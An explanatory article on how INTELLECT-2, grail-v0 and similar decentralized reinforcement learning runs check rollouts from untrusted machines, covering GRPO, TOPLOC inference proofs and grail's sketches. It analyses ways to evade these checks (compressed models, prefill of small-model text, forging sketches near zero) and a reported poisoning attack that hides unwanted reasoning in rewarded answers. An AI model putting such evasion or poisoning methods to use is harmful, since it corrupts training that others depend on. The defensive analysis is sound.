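# How INTELLECT-2 and other open decentralized reinforcement learning runs checked work from untrusted machines

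## What outside machines contribute and what can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally do all of this inside one data centre. Since 2025, several projects have handed part of the work to strangers' machines over the internet. This gives the projects computing power they do not have to buy, but the owner of an outside machine can send back anything, and the model will learn from whatever the project accepts.

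### Learning from answers that a program can grade

Most of the tasks have answers that a program can check, chiefly in mathematics and code. INTELLECT-2, the largest of the reinforcement learning runs open to strangers, followed the method set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). For a mathematics problem, the model has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and a program compares it with the known solution. For a programming problem, a compiler runs the model's code against prepared test cases. DeepSeek-AI did not use neural networks to grade these tasks, because models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs. With these simple rules, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

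The policy is the model being trained, at a particular version of its weights. A rollout is one attempt by a model at a task. It consists of the prompt, the tokens (words or pieces of words) the model generated, and the reward for those tokens.

A reward on its own carries little information. If the policy solves a problem every time, one more success is no news. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, deals with this by having the policy answer each prompt several times and scoring each answer against the others. When a group of $G$ answers earns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, answer $i$ has the advantage

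$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. With only one right answer in the group, that answer's advantage is +3.87. With 16 equal rewards there is nothing to compare, and the group teaches the model nothing. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias, since it gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

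The optimizer then raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) stress in *Hail to the Thief* that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, which matters a good deal once strangers write the answers. The update reinforces everything in a well-rewarded answer, including words that had nothing to do with solving the problem.

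### Why strangers get the rollouts

Generating rollouts demands less of a machine than computing updates does. To update a model with 32 billion parameters, the trainer spreads the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's records over many GPUs that exchange data constantly. A machine that generates rollouts needs a copy of the weights, does not wait for other workers, and sends back text. If it is slow, it delivers less, and if it drops out, the others carry on. According to *INTELLECT-2*, Prime Intellect's launch post for the run, a machine with four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards was enough to take part.

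Rollouts also use most of the compute. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that inference (running the model to produce text) took about four times as much compute as training, or 4.5 times in another passage. This is partly because, under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a group of rollouts with equal rewards. The project discarded those groups, and workers kept generating until a full batch of useful ones had come in.

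Checking a rollout is much faster than producing it. A worker has to generate its answer one token at a time, a process called decode. A validator already has the finished text, so it can run all of it through the model in one parallel pass, called prefill. Jaghouar and colleagues put the speed advantage at up to 100 times. A project can therefore outsource most of its computing, do the weight updates itself, and still check the rollouts that workers return.

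### Four projects

| Project | Dates | Model | What outside machines supplied | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | Spring 2025 | 32 billion parameters, starting from QwQ-32B | Rollouts for one shared policy | Finished; model, data and code public |
| RL Swarm (Gensyn) | From 2025 | Many small models, one or more per node | Rollouts that other nodes could train on | Paused |
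| grail-v0 (Templar Research) | Around the end of 2025 | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Rollouts for one shared policy | Run finished; developer left its host network in April 2026 |
| Psyche (Nous Research) | From 2025 | Consilience, 40 billion parameters, in the first run | Model updates | More runs announced, reinforcement learning to come later |

INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, an open model already trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning. Over two weeks, Prime Intellect ran two main experiments on 285,000 tasks: 259,000 mathematics problems and the rest Python programming challenges. A correct answer received a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Each prompt also included a target length, and every token above or below it reduced the reward by 0.0003, so an answer 1,000 tokens off lost 0.3.

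INTELLECT-2 improved only slightly on QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, from 64.8 to 64.9 on the 2025 AIME, from 66.1 to 67.8 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, and from 66.3 to 66.8 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. It fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), dated 11 May, attributes the small gains to QwQ-32B's earlier training, which had left little room to improve. These scores are weak evidence about the checks. They don't depend on any number that a worker reported, and gross corruption of the training data would probably have shown up in them. But each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the 2.2-point gain on the 2024 edition amounts to less than one problem.

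The small model in Templar Research's *grail-v0* had much more room to improve. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 12.7% to 47.6% over 100 training windows (rounds of about six minutes). A conventional centralized run with similar settings followed nearly the same learning curve. Only one run of each kind was compared, but this is the more direct comparison because it sets rollouts from outside machines beside rollouts that the experimenters generated themselves. The network ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its own token for computing work. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that grail's developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor on 9 April 2026. The company's founder alleged that a Bittensor co-founder had cut off token payments to its projects.

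RL Swarm has no shared policy. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which each node trains its own model and sends its rollouts to the others as plain text, using a method called SAPO. Thousands of nodes joined the public demonstration. Gensyn's *RL Swarm (Paused)* now lists no official swarms.

Psyche's first run was pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* puts reinforcement learning later, after supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining involves no rollouts, so the outside machines (called clients in Psyche) sent in changes to the model itself. The test network was not fully open at first. Nous Research's *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA* said that providers would first have to pass a screening.

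### One step of INTELLECT-2

In INTELLECT-2, worker machines generated rollouts, validators checked them, and the trainer used the accepted rollouts to update the model's weights. Outsiders owned the workers. The project trusted the validators, the trainer, and the relay servers that passed the weights along.

A step began when the trainer published a new version of the policy, a 62 GB file. The file took 14 minutes on average to reach all the workers, and those with good connections started before the others had finished downloading. Each worker computed a checksum, a short fingerprint of the file, and compared it with the trainer's. If the two differed, the worker discarded the file and tried the next version. This protected honest participants, who could be penalized for unknowingly using damaged weights.

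The worker looked up which step still needed rollouts and selected its tasks by a fixed rule. It generated answers, ran the grading program on them itself, and used a method called TOPLOC to record a short proof of which model had processed the text. It then uploaded all of this in one data file. The upload triggered a blockchain entry, which prompted the validators to check the file. They accepted or rejected it as a whole. If they rejected it, the worker lost its place in the pool and was also slashed, meaning it lost a deposit or earned credit.

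In the experiment with shorter answers, the first file arrived about 10 minutes after the broadcast, and validation typically took less than a minute. Enough accepted rollouts for a batch had accumulated after 22 minutes, or 29 in the experiment with longer answers. A batch held 4,096 rollouts, with 16 answers to each of 256 prompts. The trainer processed it in eight updates of 512 rollouts each, which took another 21 or 22 minutes, and the next broadcast followed.

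In the meantime, workers kept generating with the weights they had, so the trainer always learned from rollouts made with weights at least two steps old. Before the run, Prime Intellect had tested lags of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found no loss in learning. Some lag was therefore part of the design, and a validator had to check whether the weights behind a rollout were within the permitted lag.

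GRPO needs the probability that the policy gave to each token. Workers could have reported these probabilities, but their inference software produced numerically unstable values, so the trainer recomputed them. The trainer also capped how strongly a single token could count in an answer with a negative advantage, because uncapped values had made training unstable. Prime Intellect introduced both measures for engineering reasons, but recomputing the probabilities also leaves a dishonest worker one fewer number to falsify, and the cap should limit the damage from text that the policy would almost never have written.

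### Faults in a submission

A file of rollouts can be wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one fault may be blind to the next.

- The worker ran a different model, or a compressed copy that stores each weight with fewer bits and is cheaper to run. The trainer then corrects its policy for answers that another model gave.
- The worker ran the right model with outdated weights, beyond the permitted lag.
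- The tokens came from another source. A smaller model may have written them, or a person may have pasted in a solution, edited the opening words or cut the answer short. The right model can still read such a text afterwards and yield genuine internal values for it, so evidence that the right model processed a text does not settle who wrote it.
- The worker chose its own tasks, for instance easy ones or ones it had already solved.
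- The reward is false.
- The worker selected among its answers, generating more than it submitted. Every submitted answer can be authentic while the group misstates how often the policy succeeds.
- The file is broken: columns are missing, a value is absurd, or the format crashes the program that loads it.

A single false reward distorts the advantage of every answer in its group, because each advantage depends on the group average. In the earlier group, which had 4 right answers out of 16, marking one wrong answer as right raises its advantage from −0.58 to +1.48. The advantage of each of the four answers that really are right falls from +1.73 to +1.48, and that of each of the 11 remaining wrong answers falls from −0.58 to −0.67.

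The same fault can have different causes. The simplest is a mistake, for example when a download breaks off, a worker misses a new version, or a configuration file sets the wrong precision. Even correct work varies a little because different GPUs and software libraries round differently, so a validator that required an exact match would reject honest workers.

Workers have a stronger motive to save money when a network pays for output. Grail scored its workers, called miners, by the number of valid rollouts they delivered per window. A single A100, a data-centre GPU, delivered about 128 with the standard software, while the top miner delivered more than 7,000. Templar Research attributes the difference to more hardware and better code, which the payments were meant to encourage. But the payments also reward shortcuts, and in the early deployment miners generated text with a smaller model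 and used the correct one only for prefill. Jaghouar and colleagues expected the same motive to lead workers to end answers early, since long answers cost more to generate. Saving money is a less likely reason for workers to select which answers to submit, because the discarded answers cost money too. However, a worker short of time might submit whichever answers finish first, which would bias the group towards short ones.

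Sabotage is an attempt to harm or steer the model, even at a loss to the saboteur. Blagoev and colleagues showed in experiments that shared answers alone can be enough to do this. The grader checks only the final result and the format, so an answer with unwanted content in its reasoning can still earn full reward without anyone falsifying the reward. Because the whole answer shares one advantage, training then reinforces the unwanted content along with the rest.

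The right response to a bad rollout depends on its cause. If the cause is an honest error, rejecting the file is enough, and a heavy penalty mainly drives away honest participants. Someone trying to save money will stop once the expected penalty exceeds the saving. A saboteur may accept the penalty, so the check has to catch the bad rollout before the trainer uses it.

### Checking a contribution or outvoting it

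There is an older approach to untrusted machines, which does without identifying the bad ones. In ordinary distributed training each machine computes a proposed change to the model, a long list of numbers, and a server averages the proposals. One machine that sends enormous numbers can ruin a plain average. Robust averaging replaces it with a statistic that extreme values cannot drag far. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines the two common versions, "Byzantine" being the field's word for a machine that may send anything. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value at each position in the list. The trimmed mean removes the largest and smallest fraction $\beta$ of the $m$ values at each position and averages the set $U_k$ that remains:

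$$u_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,m} \sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

If five machines send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for one position, the plain mean is 10.84. The median is 1.1, and so is the trimmed mean with $\beta = 0.2$. Both methods limit the damage, but neither shows whether the fifth machine was broken, dishonest or just unusual.

The trimmed mean and the median tolerate some faulty machines, but both can leave errors that adding machines does not remove. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derives an error for the trimmed mean of order $\alpha/\sqrt{n} + 1/\sqrt{nm}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, when $m$ machines hold $n$ examples each and a fraction $\alpha$ of the machines are faulty. The first term does not contain $m$, so more machines do not remove it if the share of faulty ones stays the same. The median can go wrong even when every machine is honest. *Learning from History for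 Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the example of a lopsided distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26, where a server using the median settles on the wrong value however many machines it has. These methods seem especially poorly suited to reinforcement learning on hard problems, because when one answer in 16 is right, that answer is the outlier, and most of what the model could learn comes from it.

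Verification accepts or rejects each contribution on its own evidence and does not change how contributions are averaged. INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 both used it, but differed in when training could use a contribution. INTELLECT-2's trainer read only files that had passed, whereas grail's trainer used new rollouts from miners with a good record while validators were still checking them, at the known risk that a bad batch could influence one window. The public RL Swarm demonstration used neither approach. Its nodes drew other nodes' rollouts uniformly at random without filtering them, although each node computed the rewards itself. In Psyche, where contributions are lists of numbers of the kind robust averaging was designed for, some clients act as witnesses to the work of others.

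Validators also need something to compare a contribution with. In INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0, they had the weights that workers were supposed to run, so they could recompute what an honest worker would have obtained. RL Swarm's nodes ran different models, which rules out most such comparisons. Blagoev and colleagues recommend their check on token probabilities mainly for networks where every node has the same model.

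## Proving that the right model was run

INTELLECT-2 and grail-v0 had workers submit inference proofs, which are short records of the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally at each token position). Validators recomputed the hidden states with their own copy of the weights and allowed small differences, because an exact comparison would often reject honest workers.

### Why an exact comparison fails

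A cryptographic hash turns any file into a short code, and changing one bit of the file changes the whole code. If every machine computed identical hidden states, a worker could send a hash of its hidden states, and the validator could compare it with a hash of the ones it computed itself.

GPUs round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. INTELLECT-2's workers loaded the model in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps eight significant binary digits. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs usually keep more digits while they sum, which reduces the error but does not remove it.

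Each number in a hidden state comes from sums of thousands of products, which the GPU splits into pieces and adds in parallel. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU programs split the sums differently at different batch sizes to run as fast as possible. The result for one prompt can therefore depend on how many other prompts the machine is processing. It can also depend on the type and number of GPUs, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

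These tiny differences can change the text by changing which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked its most probable token. Repeating a run on the same equipment does not guarantee a match either. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 4 of 20 repeated runs differed from the original.

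One remedy is to make every machine add numbers in the same order. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that does this. Its checker settles disputes by testing whether two outputs are equal. Gensyn developed reproducible GPU programs for a similar purpose. But a fixed order gives up some of the parallelism that makes GPUs fast, and every participant has to run compatible software. INTELLECT-2 accepted many kinds of GPU, and its validators used prefill where workers had used decode, so validators and workers added in different orders even on identical GPUs.

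Rounding disturbs small hidden values proportionally more than large ones. If two machines differ by 0.03 on a value of 9, the discrepancy is a third of one percent, but the same difference on a value of 0.02 can flip its sign. Small values often arise when large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, and the rounding errors in those terms need not cancel with them. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) found in *TOPLOC* that the largest values had the lowest error rates, and they built their proof from those.

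### How TOPLOC builds and checks a proof

A worker builds one proof for every 32 tokens it generates.

1. It takes the model's final hidden states for the 32 tokens and lays them end to end. In Llama 3.1 8B each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so the list has 131,072 entries and takes up 262 KB.
2. It picks the 128 entries with the largest absolute values and notes the index (the place in the list) and the value of each.
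3. It looks for a modulus, a number to divide by, that leaves a different remainder for each of the 128 indices. This step shortens the indices, because two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 numbers and the list is twice as long as that.
4. It finds the polynomial that passes through 128 points, with the remainders as the $x$ coordinates and the hidden values as the $y$ coordinates. Through 128 such points there is exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less.
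5. It sends the modulus and the 128 coefficients of the polynomial. At two bytes each, these make 258 bytes.

Prime Intellect's software package, *TOPLOC*, does step 4 by treating the 16 bits of each value as an integer and working modulo a prime so that every coefficient fits into two bytes. Its documentation includes a small example run with four values per proof, where each proof takes ten bytes, two for the modulus and two for each of the four coefficients.

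Listing 128 indices and 128 values would take more than 512 bytes. The polynomial roughly halves this because it leaves out the indices, which the validator can find itself. The validator runs the prompt and the submitted answer through its own copy of the model in prefill, concatenates the hidden states and picks its own 128 largest entries. It divides each index by the worker's modulus, evaluates the polynomial at the remainder, and compares the result with its own value. The polynomial returns the worker's value at any index that both machines picked, but at other indices it usually returns an arbitrary number, which is almost never close to the validator's value.

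The comparison has two parts, which follow the way bf16 stores a number:

$$v = \pm\, 2^{e}\left(1 + \frac{m}{128}\right)$$

Here $e$ is the exponent, which gives the rough size, and $m$ is the mantissa, a whole number from 0 to 127 that gives the finer detail. The validator counts how many of the 128 exponents disagree. Where they agree, it computes the mean and median of the differences between the two mantissas.

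### A toy proof with three values

Suppose a worker's three largest hidden values are 9 at index 3, 5 at index 14 and −6.5 at index 25. A modulus of 11 will not do, since all three indices leave a remainder of 3. A modulus of 10 leaves 3, 4 and 5. In ordinary arithmetic, the polynomial through the points (3, 9), (4, 5) and (5, −6.5) is

$$P(x) = -24 + 22.25x - 3.75x^2$$

and the proof consists of the four numbers 10, −24, 22.25 and −3.75.

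If the worker is honest, a validator on a different GPU finds its largest values by magnitude at the same three indices, but its values of 9.0625, 4.96875 and −6.5 differ from the worker's. The validator evaluates the polynomial at 3, 4 and 5 to recover the worker's values.

| Index | Worker's value | Validator's value | Exponents | Mantissas | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9.0625 | 3 and 3 | 16 and 17 | 1 |
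| 14 | 5 | 4.96875 | 2 and 2 | 32 and 31 | 1 |
| 25 | −6.5 | −6.5 | 2 and 2 | 80 and 80 | 0 |

No exponent disagrees. The mantissas differ by 0.67 on average, with a median of 1, so the proof passes.

Suppose the worker ran a different model. The validator runs the right one and finds its largest values, 8.5, 4.5 and −7, at indices 7, 14 and 28, which have remainders 7, 4 and 8. The polynomial gives −52 at 7 and −86 at 8, where the validator has 8.5 and −7, so those two exponents disagree. At 4 it gives 5, which has the same exponent as the validator's 4.5, so that value agrees by chance. With 128 values, it is very unlikely that a third of them would agree by chance.

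### What the experiments showed

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, INTELLECT-1-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, with prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In the honest runs, they varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing one model, and the program that computed attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. In the dishonest runs, they changed the model, the prompt or the numerical precision.

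The TOPLOC paper proposes three thresholds for bf16. A proof fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, if the mean mantissa difference exceeds 10, or if the median mantissa difference exceeds 8. At most 28 exponents differed in honest runs, while at least 67 differed when the prompt was altered. The threshold of 38 is closer to 28 than to 67, so it leaves more margin against missing an altered prompt than against rejecting an honest proof. With these thresholds, the method made no errors of either kind in the paper's tests.

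Finding no errors in a test does not rule out errors in a training run. An answer of 3,200 tokens carries 100 proofs, so an INTELLECT-2 batch of 4,096 such answers would carry 409,600. If one honest proof in a million failed, and one failed proof were enough to reject a file, Prime Intellect would wrongly reject at least one file in roughly one step out of three. INTELLECT-2 also slashed workers for rejected files, so even a very low rate of false alarms would matter to honest participants.

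The thresholds also allow errors larger than rounding noise. In the package's sample run, Prime Intellect multiplied all hidden values by 1.01, and the mantissas moved by 1 to 2 units on average. At that rate, every value would have to be off by roughly 4% to reach the median threshold of 8, so a worker whose model is off by less than that could pass.

### What the proof costs

INTELLECT-2's workers built the proofs on the CPU while the GPU kept generating text. They processed the hidden states every 32 tokens, so they never had to store a whole answer's hidden states. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, building the proofs this way reduced the number of tokens generated per second by about 1%. Each 3,200-token answer came with about 26 KB of proofs.

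The validator needs more computing, since it must hold a copy of the weights on a GPU and run one prefill over each answer it checks. Jaghouar and colleagues estimate that checking an answer this way is up to 100 times faster than generating it, whereas Karvonen and colleagues say prefill has three to five times the throughput of generation in practice. The two estimates probably describe different conditions. Generating one answer at a time leaves most of a GPU idle, while generating hundreds at once uses it much more fully, which reduces prefill's advantage. INTELLECT-2's workers had good reason to generate in large batches, so the lower estimate may be closer to the computing its validators saved.

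Zero-knowledge proofs, a stronger kind of proof from cryptography, let a machine show that it carried out a computation correctly without the checker repeating the computation or seeing the model's weights. They are very slow to produce. For zkLLM, a 2024 system, Karvonen and colleagues report 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for each token on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. (Ong and colleagues list the 803 seconds as validation time.) At those rates, a 2,000-token answer would take nearly 23 days for the first step and more than 18 days for the second.

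Zero-knowledge proofs have since become much faster. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and checking a proof takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens a minute. Large models still take a long time to prove. *Seal, Then Sample* reports about 13.9 hours for a single run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, even though its method proves only a random sample of the computation. Verifying that proof took 46 seconds on a CPU.

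At 86 tokens a minute, one prover would take about 106 days to prove a batch of 4,096 answers of 3,200 tokens each. INTELLECT-2 completed a step in well under an hour. The main benefit of zero-knowledge proofs is that they allow checking without the weights. This was also of little use to INTELLECT-2, which published its weights to every worker anyway.

SVIP, another method from 2024, is closer to TOPLOC in the amount of computation it needs. The machine that runs the model returns a condensed form of its hidden states, and a small neural network, trained in advance for that model, tests whether they fit the prompt. The SVIP paper reports verification times below 0.01 seconds per prompt. Unlike TOPLOC, SVIP requires this training and a secret that the tested machine must not learn. Training the network in advance suits a company that offers one fixed model for months, but in reinforcement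 learning the policy changes at every step, so the network would have to be retrained or shown to work on each new version.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes another weakness of methods like SVIP that test a service after it has returned its answers. A dishonest provider can send the test questions to the advertised model and other users' questions to a cheaper one. Liu proposes making the provider commit to a record of its hidden states before it learns which parts the checker will open. INTELLECT-2's upload procedure had a similar effect because workers sent the proofs together with the rollouts.

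### What a valid TOPLOC proof leaves open

A worker can save money by compressing the model. Jaghouar and colleagues write that TOPLOC reliably detects compressed models, but Ong and colleagues list 8-bit inference (fp8) among the method's limits. Their precision tests compared 32-bit with 16-bit arithmetic, whereas a worker trying to save money would use 8 or 4 bits.

Karvonen and colleagues independently tested the harder cases and found that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds failed to detect small deviations such as compression. But a classifier they trained on TOPLOC's measurements recognized a model compressed to 4 bits from a handful of tokens, so the proofs contained enough information, and the weak point is the rule for accepting or rejecting them. A project could change that rule without asking workers to send anything new, but it would need a good sample of honest results from the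 GPUs its workers own.

The variety of hardware makes this difficult. In one experiment, Karvonen and colleagues compressed only the model's stored intermediate results, to 8 bits. They measured detection by AUC, which is 1 when a test perfectly separates honest from dishonest work. When the worker and the validator both used an H200 GPU, TOPLOC needed less than one byte per token to reach 0.999 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. When the worker used an A100 instead, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to reach 0.999 and about 7 to reach 0.95. INTELLECT-2's proofs used about 8 bytes per token. The validator could still combine evidence from many stretches of text, but checking each stretch against a fixed threshold does not do so.

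The same researchers propose Activation-DiFR as an alternative. The worker and the validator each multiply the hidden state by the same random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and the validator measures the distance between the two results. In the mixed-hardware test, this reached 0.999 with 7.25 bytes per token. TOPLOC uses only the largest values, whereas a random projection combines all of them, so it can detect an error spread thinly over the whole hidden state.

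A second limit, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge, is that light fine-tuning (a little extra training) may alter the hidden states too little for TOPLOC to detect. In reinforcement learning, each version of the policy is a lightly fine-tuned copy of the one before. In one-covenant's *grail* repository, for example, the changes between versions are so small that the trainer saves about 99% of the bandwidth by publishing only those changes. TOPLOC may therefore be unable to distinguish weights from two steps ago, which INTELLECT-2 allowed, from weights from three steps ago.

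This limit probably does less harm than the one on compression. If two versions produce nearly the same hidden states, they also give nearly the same probabilities to each token, so the trainer can learn almost as well from the older version's answers as from the newer one's. As a worker falls further behind, its rollouts become less useful and its proofs easier to reject. But the proof alone cannot enforce an exact limit on lag.

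The third limit applies to every proof made from hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a proof shows only that the hidden states match the text, so a worker can generate an answer with a small model, run that answer through the right model in prefill, and still pass.

### Grail's four-byte sketch

Grail's proof also uses the largest hidden values, but it condenses each token separately. Templar Research describes three steps.

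The miner selects the 32 hidden values with the largest absolute size at that token, then replaces each with a bucket number between −15 and +15. Each sign has 16 buckets, which are wider for larger values because a few hidden values are far larger than the rest. If the buckets had equal widths, most would cover the range of these few, and the many smaller values would be lumped together. Small rounding errors usually leave a value in the same bucket.

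Finally, the miner multiplies each bucket number $b_i$ by a random coefficient $r_i$ between −127 and +127 and adds up the products:

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{32} r_i\, b_i \pmod{2147483647}$$

The coefficients come from public randomness, so both sides use the same ones. The sum $s$ is the sketch, which takes up four bytes, half of what TOPLOC uses per token. The validator picks 16 token positions, computes its own sketches there, and accepts if each differs from the miner's by no more than a set tolerance. The tolerance starts at 50 and grows to a maximum of about 100 for later tokens, where more numerical differences have accumulated.

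Suppose there are only three values, in buckets 12, −9 and 7, with coefficients 50, −3 and −110. The sketch is 600 + 27 − 770 = −143. If rounding on the validator's GPU pushes the second value into bucket −10, the validator gets −140, which is within the base tolerance of 50. But if rounding pushes the third value into bucket 8 instead, the sum changes by 110 and an honest miner fails. About 60% of the possible coefficients are larger than 50 in size, so that moving one value to an adjacent bucket is enough to exceed the base tolerance. The scheme therefore depends on honest machines almost never disagreeing about a bucket at the tested positions. Templar Research reported practically no false alarms in the early deployment.

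### How hard the sketch is to forge

Templar Research puts the security of the 16 sketches together at 148 bits, meaning that a forger's chance is about 1 in $2^{148}$. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a later paper on the same network, repeats the figure. The estimate starts from the largest possible sum, 32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960. Sketches can therefore take 121,921 different values from −60,960 to +60,960. With a tolerance of 100 in each direction, the validator accepts 201 of them. If all values were equally likely, a guess would succeed with a probability of

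$$\frac{201}{121{,}921} \approx 0.16\%$$

and 16 correct guesses in a row would have a probability of about $2^{-148}$.

Sketch values near zero are more likely than values near 60,960 because positive and negative products usually partly cancel. A value near 60,960 requires all 32 products to have the same sign and nearly their maximum size. Zero is therefore a much better guess than a number picked at random.

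How much better is the author's own calculation, which rests on several assumptions. The coefficients are independent and uniform between −127 and +127. Each bucket number is as likely to be positive as negative, independently of the others. The 16 positions are independent too, the tolerance is 100 throughout, and the forger sends zero every time without running the model. A sum of 32 such products is close to a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation

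$$\sigma = \sqrt{32 \cdot \overline{r^2} \cdot \overline{b^2}}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average square of the coefficients, about 5,419, and $\overline{b^2}$ that of the bucket numbers. If the bucket numbers are spread evenly from −15 to +15, $\overline{b^2}$ is 80 and $\sigma$ about 3,700. A guess of zero then lands within the tolerance 2.2% of the time, and the 16 sketches together provide about 89 bits. If all 32 values fall into the outermost buckets, which is the best case for the validator, $\sigma$ is about 6,200, the guess succeeds 1.3% of the time, and the total is about 100 bits.

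So the published figure is too high by roughly 50 to 60 bits, but this alone would not help a forger. Even at 89 bits, the chance of success is less than one in $10^{26}$, and a miner cannot keep guessing, because grail banned miners who failed the proof. A miner also cannot test guesses privately without computing the real hidden states, which would make guessing unnecessary.

The assumption about signs is the weaker one. In many language models, a few values in the hidden state are large at almost every token and keep the same sign. A forger could run the right model on a few sample texts, note which values are usually large, and use them with the public coefficients to make a better guess than zero. The improvement depends on the model, and the 148-bit estimate does not account for it.

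The figure of 148 bits also applies only to a miner that has to guess at all 16 positions. The hidden state at each token depends on the tokens before it, so a miner cannot skip the beginning of an answer and still compute the rest correctly, but it can process most of the answer properly and fake only the end. If it fakes the last 5% and the validator picks positions uniformly at random, there is a 44% chance ($0.95^{16}$) that all 16 miss the faked part. This saves the miner little computing, but someone who wanted to alter the end of an answer would have a better chance of passing the check than 148 bits suggests.

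In April 2026, the developer erfanMhi (2026) revised Grail's sketch in *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap*, reducing the number of hidden values from 32 to 16 and raising the base tolerance from 30 to 6,000. Until then, the coefficients had been assigned to the values in order of size, so two values of almost equal size could swap places on another GPU. If they had opposite signs, the swap changed the sum a great deal. The new version orders the values by their position in the hidden state. The developer calibrated it on 545 million token positions, with six models and three types of GPU. According to the release notes, the chance of forging 32 sketches, the new minimum number of tested positions, is about $10^{-167}$.

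That figure is close to the result of assuming that a sketch is equally likely to be any number below the modulus. A tolerance of 6,000 in each direction covers 12,001 of 2,147,483,647 numbers, and the 32nd power of that fraction is about $10^{-168}$. But small bucket numbers and small coefficients cannot produce sums that fill such a range. The release notes mention no change to either, and if the coefficients still lie between −127 and +127 and the bucket numbers between −15 and +15, the sum of 16 products never exceeds 30,480 in size. By the same method as before, again with every value in an outermost bucket, $\sigma$ is about 4,400. A guess of zero would then pass at about 83% of positions, and at all 32 about once in 460 attempts. With bucket numbers spread evenly, it would pass all 32 almost half the time. In that case the sketch would add little protection against a miner that never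 ran the model, and grail would depend mainly on its other checks. A much wider range of coefficients would avoid the problem but also magnify the rounding differences that the larger tolerance was meant to absorb.

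## Checking that the tokens were sampled from that model

An inference proof shows that the right model read a text, but not that it chose the tokens. At each position $t$, the model turns the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far into a probability for every token $i$ in its vocabulary:

$$p_t(i) = \Pr(y_t = i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

An honest worker then samples the next token $y_t$, drawing it at random according to these probabilities. The hidden state used to compute $p_t$ depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens, so it is the same however the worker obtained $y_t$.

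A worker could save machine time by having a smaller model write the text and using the right model only to read it. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this saves nothing, since the worker still has to run the right model over the text. But by their own estimate of prefill's speed, reading a text takes only 20% to 33% as much machine time as writing it. If a model a tenth of the size writes the text for another 10%, the worker uses 30% to 43% of the machine time that honest work would take.

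The prefill that a validator runs to check the proof also yields $p_t$ at every position. The validator can therefore look up the probability the right model assigns to each submitted token, with almost no extra computation.

### INTELLECT-2's rule for endings

An answer ends properly when it reaches the maximum length or when the model generates an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the text. A worker who wants to save computation can append that token early. Jaghouar and colleagues therefore required every answer to reach the maximum length or end with an end-of-sequence token whose probability exceeded 0.1.

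An honest worker's answer can break this rule. Suppose the policy has just written its boxed answer and gives a 6% probability to ending there and 94% to the word "Wait", which would start a recheck of the problem. About six in 100 honest workers would draw the end token there, and the validator would reject all six answers. Such cases are probably rare, because a trained model usually gives the end token a probability near 100% once it has finished. But INTELLECT-2 rejected whole files, so if one honest answer in 1,000 ended like this, a file of 160 answers would fail about 15% of the time.

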